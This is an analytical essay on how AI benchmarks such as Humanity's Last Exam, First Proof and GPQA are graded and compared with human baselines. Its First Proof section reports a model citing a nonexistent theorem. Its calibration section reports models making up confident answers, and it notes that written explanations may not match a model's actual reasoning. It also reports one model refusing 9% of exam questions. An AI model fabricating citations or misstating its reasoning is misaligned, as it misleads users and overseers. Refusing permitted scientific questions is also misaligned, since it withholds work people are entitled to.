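HLE asks for an explanation with every answer, but a bad explanation doesn't lower the model's score. Some older studies found that grading only the final answer misses a lot of flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When o1 reached the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models, including DeepSeek-R1. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three small models on easier questions and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers.

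The best models of late 2026 are far better at proofs than the models tested in these studies, so the percentages are out of date. But the studies show that a score based on final answers can greatly overstate how often a model's argument is sound. This matters to researchers who use a model on a new problem, because they have no answer key and the argument is the main thing they can check. Marking the reasoning would also remove most of the credit for lucky guesses.

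There are good reasons not to mark the reasoning for every question. The explanation a model writes may not describe how it reached the answer, so a marker may be grading reasoning the model didn't use. Many of HLE's knowledge questions involve little reasoning to mark. Marking an argument also takes more skill than comparing two answers, and a marker with a model solution may penalise a valid alternative. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with longer human ones and reported that some of the AI proofs had missed a case. Two mathematically trained experts found that the statement did not require that case and that the proofs were correct.

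*Wrong and More Confident* gives separate marks for the answer and the reasoning. For an exam as large as HLE, specialists could check the explanations behind a random sample of, say, 200 correct answers for each leading model. The organisers could then publish the share of these answers that had sound reasoning, alongside the ordinary score.

### Calibration error

HLE uses the stated confidence to measure calibration error. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root-mean-square version is

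√[Σ (share of answers in the group) × (confidence − accuracy)²].

Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence and gets 10% of them right, then gives 20 answers at 50% confidence and gets 30% right. The gaps are 80 points and 20 points:

√(0.8 × 80² + 0.2 × 20²) = √5,200 ≈ 72 points.

The plain average of the gaps would be 68. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so the measure penalizes most heavily a model that is sometimes far too confident.

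At HLE's launch, calibration errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o got almost every question wrong, its typical confidence must have been around 90%. Phan and colleagues take these results as a sign that models make up answers instead of recognising when they can't answer a question.

That is partly true, but the filter exaggerates it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers discard those 900, the model is wrong on every remaining question while still reporting 90% confidence. Its calibration error is now 90 points, although its confidence was well judged for the questions people ask. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not on the filtering panel and still had errors of 73% and 80%, though they probably fail on many of the same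 questions as the panel models. The marking adds to the problem, because o3-mini, which also grades the answers, records a confidence of 100% whenever a model gives none.

Newer models are more accurate on HLE, which reduces their calibration error even if they remain just as confident, but GPT-5.2's error on Alibaba's corrected questions is still large, at 28 points. A low error doesn't guarantee useful confidence ratings. A model that gets 14% of an exam right and reports 14% confidence every time has no calibration error, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Artificial Analysis counts only accuracy for HLE-Diamond, but 5% of its index comes from a separate AA-Omniscience score for avoiding hallucination.

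### Rubrics for essays and proofs

An essay or a proof has no short official answer, so markers usually work from a rubric, a list of what a good response must contain. A rubric can allow partial credit or require every item. Rubrics let an exam include legal argument, historical interpretation and experimental design, but the marks then depend more on who applies the rubric.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, a 2026 study of Thailand's bar exam, shows how to test for this. Human examiners first marked essays by eight models and 42 students, and the models averaged about one mark more in total than the students. For 15 of the answers, two more examiners and a panel of language models then marked the same text using the same official answer and grading rules. No marker saw another's score. The study could therefore compare disagreement between model markers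 and examiners with disagreement among the examiners, which is the relevant standard.

Model judges can give proofs marks that are far too high. *QEDBench* (2026) compared their marks with those of human experts on university-level mathematics. Four judges gave inflated marks, with the largest average inflation, 0.36, coming from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The experts gave the best model's proofs an average of only 0.91, so that much inflation would make a mediocre set of proofs look excellent. Researchers need proofs with known faults to improve these judges. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a test set of 16 research-level proofs, 13 of them flawed, in which human referees had found 24 errors.

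### Machine-checked proof

A program can check an entire mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The kernel, a small core program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This is the most reliable form of marking, but it works only for statements that people can express formally, which excludes questions on subjects such as Tiberian Hebrew vowels.

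People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in its coverage of an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. A careless translation can make a hard problem trivial, for example by overlooking that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That check is much quicker than refereeing a long proof, but it needs a person who knows the field.

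### First Proof

In First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, specialists grade AI systems' proofs of research problems. Other mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published, so the systems cannot have seen the solutions. The first round, in February 2026, was an informal trial. A Nature news report described the second round, in June, as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

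In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and gave the resulting proofs animal names to hide which system had written them. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs, with two or three reading each one. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it, and the first two verdicts counted as a pass. An error or gap called for only minor revisions if the referees would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

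Problem 8 asked whether a certain symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger structure. The answer is yes, and three of the four systems argued for it, but none of their proofs passed because each had a major gap. An exam that marked only final answers would have given all three full marks. On Problem 4, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, but that paper contains no such theorem.

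The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and an independent researcher. A harness is software that calls AI models many times and has them check the work. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credited ProofCouncil with "six or seven" of the ten problems and attributed the uncertainty to a "somewhat murky threshold" for minor flaws.

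The published verdicts suggest a more mundane reason. ProofCouncil passed six of the nine problems it answered and submitted nothing for Problem 6, because errors from OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the harness would wait. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed Problem 6, since its main model, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, solved it and did no better than ProofCouncil on any other problem. In October, the project announced that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to reach nine, which implies a June score of seven rather than six.

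The threshold for passing was also unclear elsewhere. Problem 3 asks which probabilities satisfy a certain inequality, and nobody knows the complete answer. The human solution covers only extremely small probabilities, up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the idea behind that solution but proved the inequality for two families of values, one of them apparently new, and showed that it fails for most larger ones. The referees reasonably asked for minor revisions, but a marker who insisted on the human result would have failed the proof and reduced the score to five. With only ten problems, each borderline verdict moves the score by ten percentage points, so the score can be a rough measure of a system's ability even when experts judge each proof very well.

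The third round, in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system does best to submit only proofs that are more likely than not to be right. The penalty therefore discourages doubtful submissions and spares referees some of the work that one organiser described to Howlett as "painful, thankless".

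ProofCouncil got nine problems right for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, got seven right for $36, according to First Proof (2026). Anthropic's Siege submitted only five proofs, three of them correct. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none right. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, which a single mark for correctness would not have shown. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. It also points out that a passing solution may still contain minor errors.

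### Screening answers to unsolved questions

First Proof's referees could consult a human solution, but *UQ* (2025) asks models questions that nobody is known to have answered. Judge models screen the responses first. One of their prompts reverses HLE's instructions and has the judge work out its own full or partial solution before comparing it with the response. The judge must reject an answer that is partial, lacks detail, contains any error or merely says that the problem is open.

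Screening can save specialists a great deal of reading, but it cannot replace them. Suppose models produce 1,000 answers, of which 20 are right, and the judge passes 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Specialists then have 67 answers to read instead of 1,000, but only about a quarter of those are correct (18 right and 49 wrong). If evaluators counted every answer that passed as solved, they would report 67 solutions instead of 18.

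## Setting a human score to compare against

Whether a model's score of 50% is better than a human score depends on which people take the same exam. MMLU, the older benchmark in 57 subjects, came with two human figures. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right, and estimates that experts would get about 89.8%. GPT-3 got 44%, which was better than the workers but far below the estimate for experts.

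The expert score for MMLU was an estimate, since no group of experts took the whole test. Many of the questions came from existing exams, so the researchers used the 95th-percentile score on those exams, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such score, they made what they called an educated guess.

### Which people to compare with

An exam's makers could test a layperson, a graduate, or a specialist who answers only the questions in their own field. They could also give one specialist the whole exam, or assemble a panel with a specialist for each field. Suppose an exam covers ten fields equally, and each specialist scores 80% in their own field and 10% in each of the other nine. One specialist who takes the whole exam then averages (80 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 17%, and the panel scores 80%. The table compares a model that scores 50% with each of these. The scores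 for the layperson and the graduate are also invented.

| Who takes the exam | Human score | The model, at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson, 5% in every field | 5% | Wins by 45 points |
| Graduate, 40% in own field and 10% elsewhere | 13% | Wins by 37 points |
| One specialist, all ten fields | 17% | Wins by 33 points |
| Specialist, own field only | 80% | Depends on the field |
| Panel, one specialist per field | 80% | Loses by 30 points |

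The model scores higher than every individual who takes the whole exam but lower than the panel. How it compares with specialists in their own fields depends on how its score is spread across those fields. A model that scores 50% in every field scores lower than all ten specialists. One that scores 95% in four fields and 20% in the other six has the same average but scores higher than four of the specialists.

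The individual's total also depends on how the organisers divide knowledge into fields and weight them. With a hundred equal fields instead of ten, the same specialist averages only 10.7%, although they know as much as before. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so someone who scores 80% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere would total almost 39%, while an equally good engineer would total about 13%. Because of this weighting, the "best human" on HLE would probably be a mathematician.

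A panel with several specialists in each field needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose three specialists each have an 80% chance of being right and make mistakes independently. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but at least one of the three is right 99.2% of the time. The higher figure is a poor guide to what the panel could do in practice, because someone who already knows the answer has to pick out the right response. In the extreme case, a panel of the exam's own authors would score 100%, even on questions whose official answer is wrong.

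Someone deciding whether to ask a model or a colleague should compare the model with the specialist who would otherwise do the work. Testing a claim that AI has overtaken human knowledge requires a panel of specialists, because no one person holds much of that knowledge. One specialist's score on the whole exam is the least useful comparison, because it mostly reflects how little any person knows outside their own field.

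### The claim that experts score 90% on HLE

Many articles give HLE a human score of about 90%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) states, without giving a source, that human experts score "around 90% in their respective domains", and compares this with the 48.4% that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached by February 2026. Neuroscience News reported more vaguely that "humans excel" on the exam.

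The claim was circulating at least six months earlier. Bronsdon (2025) credited the figure to "the benchmark's research findings" in *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, a blog post for the AI evaluation company Galileo. The post describes the people who scored nearly 90% as graduate students in one place and as experts in another. Its model scores are also inconsistent: it puts the best models below 30%, but elsewhere credits GPT-4 and Claude with more than 80% on identical questions.

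Phan and colleagues report no human accuracy on HLE, for experts or anyone else, and none of these articles identifies another study that measured it. A guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, updated in August 2026, repeats the 90% figure several times, but also states that the HLE study has no comparable human result and warns against comparing models with "an invented overall human score". The 90% figure is unsupported, so it is not a suitable baseline.

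The 90% figure may have come from MMLU, whose estimated expert score is 89.8%. IntuitionLabs lists about 90% as the human score for both exams. The link to MMLU is only a guess, since no document shows anyone copying the figure from one exam to the other.

A 90% expert score is also hard to reconcile with the errors in HLE's answer key. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. If all of those answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score 84.6%. To reach 90%, experts would have to answer every other question correctly and give the same wrong answer as the key on about a third of the faulty ones. The 84.6% isn't a human score either, because it estimates how many official answers hold up under expert review, not how many questions a specialist can solve unaided.

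An expert score well below 90% would not be surprising. On GPQA, experts answering four-option multiple-choice questions in their own fields got about a third of them wrong.

### GPQA's experts and non-experts

Two of the groups described above took GPQA. Specialists scored 65% in their own field, and skilled people from other fields scored 34% with web access. The specialists had or were studying for PhDs in that field, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to study models' reasoning.

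Random guessing gives 25%, so the web research gained the non-experts only nine points. If people who didn't know an answer picked at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Specialists therefore often didn't know the answer even within their own discipline, perhaps because "physics" or "biology" is much wider than any one person's research.

Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards, which raised the experts' score from 65% to 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes the adjustment as discounting flawed questions. Dropping flawed questions is fair if the evaluator also drops them for models, but forgiving people's own mistakes gives them an allowance that no model receives. The unadjusted 65% is therefore the better figure to compare with a model's score.

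Most evaluators now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts tended to get right and most of the non-experts got wrong. The original participants' answers can't give a fair human score for this subset, because those answers decided which questions went into it. Suppose an expert has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, and the organisers keep only the questions that two experts both got right. Those two experts would score 100% on the remaining questions, but new experts would still average 65%.

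Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* nevertheless gives human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the 198 questions. The 34% is almost certainly too high for this subset, since the selection removed questions that most non-experts could answer. UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* gives an expert baseline of 69.7%, which is 138 of 198. The institute attributes this to the original paper, but the subset needed a new group of experts, and the score probably comes from the group OpenAI recruited in 2024 to compare with o1.

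Models have passed all of these figures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in the institute's December 2025 run, and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The expert score has a sampling error of about plus or minus six points, and choosing between 65%, 69.7% and 74% changes it by less than ten. Neither is enough to erase a lead of more than 20 points. On multiple-choice science questions of this kind, the best models clearly beat a typical specialist in their own discipline.

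### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT that tested teams instead of individuals. The roughly forty participants included exceptional mathematics undergraduates and people with more specialised training. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three places paid $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each, or about $33 an hour.

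Each of the eight teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved five problems, or 22%, beating the average team by less than one problem. Together, the teams solved about 35% of the problems, including all five that o4-mini solved.

The average team's score of 19% understates what a full panel of experts could do, because the advanced problems covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives 35%. This makes up for the missing specialists but allows people up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI thought the fairest figure for the competition was between the two, at about 20–30%.

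The published percentages count every problem equally, but the prizes were based on a slightly different score. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each of the five subject areas in which they solved anything. A team that wanted to win therefore had reason to attempt hard problems across several areas, even when it could have solved more of the easier ones. As a result, the percentages may understate how many problems the teams could have solved if Epoch AI had paid them to solve as many as possible.

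The eight teams also had little time. They spent about 180 person-hours in total, or roughly one person-hour per team on each problem, although specialists might need hours or days for many FrontierMath problems. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI expected people to do substantially better with more time, citing work on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off.

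Epoch AI then tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, and Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30–50%. But the same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly double the 19% it had scored on the full benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged the discrepancy and suggested that the competition's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their level.

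If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same proportion, the range would fall to about 15–27%, but nobody knows whether it did. Epoch AI also picked problems to suit the participants' backgrounds, so the same eight teams would probably do worse on the full range of subjects, while a full panel with several days might do much better. Some correct human answers may have lost marks, since Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the original FrontierMath problems a year later. The competition shows that o4-mini was about as good as a strong team working quickly, but it can't show when models overtook the best mathematicians with enough time to think.

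### Doctors and hard diagnoses

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, that compared Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on a task closer to the physicians' daily work. Both worked through simulated patient cases and had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

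Letting the physicians look things up made the comparison fairer than a test of memory. The choice of generalists matters more for the very hard cases, because a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call in a specialist. A kidney specialist facing a rare kidney disease might do much better than 36%, so the 47-point gap shows the AI's advantage over the first doctor a patient might see, but doesn't show how it compares with a hospital's specialists. The emergency result is more useful for everyday care because generalists do see such patients, and the AI still led by 33 points.

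The physicians scored 11 points higher on the more typical cases, while the AI scored three points lower. The features that make a case hard for doctors may therefore have had little effect on the AI, although the two sets of cases could differ in other ways. Medical journals tend to publish cases that puzzled the doctors who treated them, so a test built from those cases puts human candidates at a disadvantage.

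### Questions chosen to defeat one side

HLE's question selection favours humans, because its adversarial filtering removed questions that models could answer but applied no such filter to human candidates. The effect on a comparison can be very large. Suppose a model and a group of specialists each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, with no connection between which ones they get right. If the organisers keep only the 400 questions the model missed, the model scores 0% on them and the specialists score 60%. Keeping only the 400 that the specialists missed would reverse the scores.

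Models and people often struggle with the same questions, so the actual effect would be smaller. It would also be smaller for a model released in late 2026 than for those on HLE's original panel, but its direction is the same for any model that shares the panel's weaknesses. Even if experts had taken HLE in January 2025 and scored 90%, the gap between their score and GPT-4o's would have exaggerated how far GPT-4o was from expert level on academic questions in general.

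A better remedy than also filtering on human failure, which would push both scores towards zero and leave very little to compare, is to choose the questions for their academic value before any model or test candidate attempts them, then give both the same set. HLE's organisers could still partly fix the problem by testing specialists and models on a random sample of the questions that the original panel answered correctly. If both did well, readers would know that the gap on HLE came largely from the filter.

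### What a fair human score for HLE would take

A badly measured human score can become the basis for a famous milestone. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the example of ImageNet, a large image-recognition contest. Researchers had put the human error rate at 5.1%, and in 2015 a team announced that its model was the first to surpass human-level performance. A later, more careful investigation reached a very different result. The contest's images included 118 breeds of dog, so people who weren't trained to tell them apart were bound to make mistakes. The textbook criticises the habit of accepting "whatever number comes out of some ad-hoc testing protocol" as human accuracy.

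*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists what readers need to judge a human score. Developers who give one should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human score should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and what they used instead. HLE's organisers could reasonably have explained that their exam was too broad and expensive to give to people, and saying so might have made it harder for the 90% figure to spread.

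A human score could be affordable, because a panel can answer a sample of the 2,500 questions. Picking 200 at random and paying a suitable specialist $100 an hour for two hours on each would cost $40,000, or 8% of HLE's prize pool. If the panel scored 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 points, which is small enough to tell whether a model at 50% is far behind. Having a second specialist answer each question would double the cost and show how much the result depends on who answers. Scores for separate subjects would need many more questions, since 20 in one subject would leave a margin of about 18 points.

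The organisers would have to decide how narrowly to match people to questions. An ornithologist seems a reasonable choice for the hummingbird question, but an expert in the tail muscles of birds would have a better chance. If the organisers keep narrowing the search until somebody knows the answer, they will eventually recruit the question's author or one of the author's students. They should fix the list of specialities and recruit people before assigning any questions, and exclude anyone who wrote or reviewed questions for the exam.

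People and models should also have the same access to outside information. A closed-book test favours models on questions of fact, because specialists normally work with a library and the web. The organisers could run the exam twice, once with search for both sides and once without. In the run with search, they would have to block the online copies of HLE for people as well as models, since either could copy the official answers.

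Equal time is harder to define, because a model can write hundreds of pages while a person is still reading the question. Recording the specialists' answers after 15 minutes, two hours and a full day, and publishing the cost of each next to the cost of the model's run, would be more informative. Readers could then see whether people were still improving when they had to stop. The specialists and the model should each give one final answer, or the same number of answers with the same rule for choosing between them. If a question counts as solved when any of eight specialists gets it right, the model should also get eight attempts, with any correct one counting.

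Specialists' pay should depend partly on correct answers. Someone on a flat fee may give up on a tedious calculation that a model would finish, and their score then measures patience as much as knowledge. The bonuses should follow the exam's scoring, so that specialists are rewarded for the same thing the model is scored on. The organisers should mark every response with the same judge and the same corrected answer key. They would also have to supervise the specialists, because someone could paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own.

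## Running the exam and reporting a score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has at least four published HLE scores. Scale AI got 34.4% on all 2,500 questions without tools, the figure in Wikipedia's article on the exam. Alibaba's HLE-Verified team got 39.0% on the text-only questions, and 46.8% after correcting the faulty ones. Anthropic reported 53.1% with tools such as web search, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects developers' own results. All four figures may be accurate, but comparing one of them with a rival model's score requires knowing which questions and tools were used for each.

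### What to state with a score

Whoever publishes a score should state the version of the exam, whether it included the image questions, which tools the model had, how many attempts it made, how much reasoning effort it used, what the run cost, which judge marked the answers, and who ran the test.

HLE now exists in several versions, and a model's score may depend on which one is used. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* covers an early set of 2,700 questions, and models scored about the same on it as on the final 2,500. HLE-Rolling replaces questions with harder ones, which could lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

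The text-only set has 2,158 questions. Mathematics makes up 45% of them, according to *ReThinker* (2026), compared with 41% of the full exam. Models usually score about two points higher on this set than on the full exam. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 54.0% on the full exam and 55.5% on the text-only set, using tools both times.

Tools make a larger difference. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to an online digest of Anthropic's report on the model. With tools, the model could also use up to three million tokens (word fragments) per question, summarising its notes every 50,000. The 7.9-point gain may therefore come partly from the larger token allowance.

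The number of attempts is easy to hide. Some developers offer a "Heavy" version of a model, which works on a question several times in parallel and combines the results into one answer. Because only that answer is submitted, the developer can truthfully report one attempt per question. With tools, xAI's Grok 4 scored 38.6% and Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. On the text-only set, the Heavy versions of Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch scored 6.1 and 5.4 points higher than the standard versions.

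Counting any success among several attempts raises a score much further, and requiring every attempt to succeed lowers it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity’s First Exam*, using easy everyday questions in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single questions right. They scored 100% when one correct answer per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when all four had to be correct. The spread would probably be wider on HLE, because models' answers there are less certain. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right would score 94% if one correct attempt in four was enough and 6% if all four had to be correct.

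Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its overall index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 55 for $1.27. A buyer might well prefer GPT-6.1 Sol to Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but a list of scores without costs would rank it lower. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token than for the previous version, but the cost per index task at maximum effort roughly doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

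An exam also needs a stated rule for handling refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that can pass a sensitive question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of its index tasks, mostly scientific questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and scored a record 53%, about seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. That score combines the work of two models. If Opus 4.8 got 46% of the refused questions right, as it did on the whole exam, it supplied about four of the 53 points. Fable 5 would still have kept a narrow lead if every refusal had been marked wrong.

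Testers also use different judges. Scale AI uses o3-mini, while Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 mark Mythos Preview. LLM Stats, a website that compares models, lists HLE scores for 74 models, all reported by their developers. Scores from outside testers are also hard to interpret if the testers leave out the conditions. LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam* gives that model 13.6%, while Alibaba's team got 30.0% and Anthropic reported 43.2% with tools. LayerLens probably ran it with little or no extended reasoning.

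### False records

Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 score almost the same on HLE when both use tools, at 54.0% and 54.7%. But There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, listed Kimi's score with tools and Opus 4.7's score without them, 46.9%, which put Kimi at the top. A reader would wrongly conclude that a model anyone can download had beaten Anthropic's best public model by seven points.

Different test conditions can reverse the ranking of two models. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which tests without tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 45.9% to 34.4%. In the developers' own tests with tools, Opus 4.6 led by 53.1% to 51.4%, so either company could cite the comparison in which its own model wins. Tools may help Opus more than Gemini, or Anthropic may have used a higher effort setting than Scale AI did.

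Text-only scores can also produce false records. Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text-only set and 44.4% on the full exam, a gap three times the usual one. Those scores mean about 1,094 correct answers out of 2,158 and about 1,110 out of 2,500. If both came from the same run, Grok got only about 16 of the 342 image questions right, or 5%. The same calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives 44%. Either Grok was remarkably bad with images or xAI used different settings for the two scores, so adding "text only" to the claim "Grok passed 50% on HLE" doesn't qualify it enough.

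Zoom AI started its list because of this confusion, and complains that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the current HLE record. The list separates the full and text-only sets and marks systems whose developers mention blocking leaked answers. However, Zoom also competes on the exam, and the list's dates need checking. It dates GPT-5's score to December 2025, although OpenAI released the model in August.

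### The scores since January 2025

The table gives scores on the original exam. Phan and colleagues tested the first three models. The scores without tools for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Scale AI's leaderboard, as quoted in *AI Models Score 38.3% on a Test Designed to Be Unsolvable* (2026). Claude Fable 5's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. The models' developers reported nearly all the other scores.

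| Date | System | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7 | – |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | – |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4 (text only) | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | – | 26.6 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | 35.2 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 45.8 |
| December 2025 | Zoom Federated AI | – | 53.0 |
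| February 2026 | Poetiq Meta-System | – | 55.0 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 58.7 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5 (text only) | 64.5 |

Without tools, the best score rose from 8.0% to 56.8% in fifteen months. Tools added between 5 and 10 points for every model in the table that was scored both with and without them, so a jump of that size between two models may only mean that the second could search the web. Progress on the original exam then seems to have slowed. Fable 5 did no better than Mythos Preview, and no model released by late July beat either of them with tools. Scale Labs has since added Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, which scored 46.1% without tools. The best score on its list is 54.8%.

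Artificial Analysis published the newest results, for HLE-Diamond, on 27 October 2026. The results come from a single run without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 37%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but on the knowledge questions Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%.

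These scores can't be added to the table, because Fable 5's 55.5% and Opus 5.5's 68% come from different sets of questions. Some of the apparent 12-point gain may come from the change of exam, and a tester could find out how much by running Fable 5 on HLE-Diamond. HLE-Diamond results also differ between testers. The best score on Scale Labs' own leaderboard is 60.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is third with 53.2%, so readers should not combine the two lists.

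Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has since taken first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index with 65 points, seven more than Opus 5.5 had in October. HLE-Diamond makes up a tenth of that index, and even a perfect score on it would have put Fable 5.2 only 3.2 points ahead of Opus 5.5. At least about half of the lead must therefore come from other tests, so the index record does not show an equally large advance on the exam.

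### The forecast of 50%

When Phan and colleagues released HLE, the best score was below 10%, but they wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Whether that forecast came true depends on the test conditions.

Without tools, models did not exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 25.3% in August and about 38%, from Gemini 3 Pro, at the end of the year. The first no-tools score above 50% in the table, Mythos Preview's, came more than three months after that deadline. With tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored exactly 50.0% on the full exam on 11 December, which did not exceed the threshold. Zoom reported 53.0% on 29 December with a system that combines several companies' models. If the text-only set counts, models first exceeded 50% in July, with Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7%, though that score is doubtful.

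The forecast didn't mention tools, but the organisers' own tests didn't use them, so it is most naturally read as having narrowly failed. It was still a good forecast. Scores rose from 8% to over 50% in about fifteen months instead of the predicted twelve, and most people who saw the first scores would probably have guessed much longer.

### Margins of error

The questions in an exam are a sample of all those its makers could have asked, and a model's score would change a little with another sample. For Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, the 95% margin is

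1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) = 0.029, or 2.9 points.

GPT-6 Astra's margin is about the same. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

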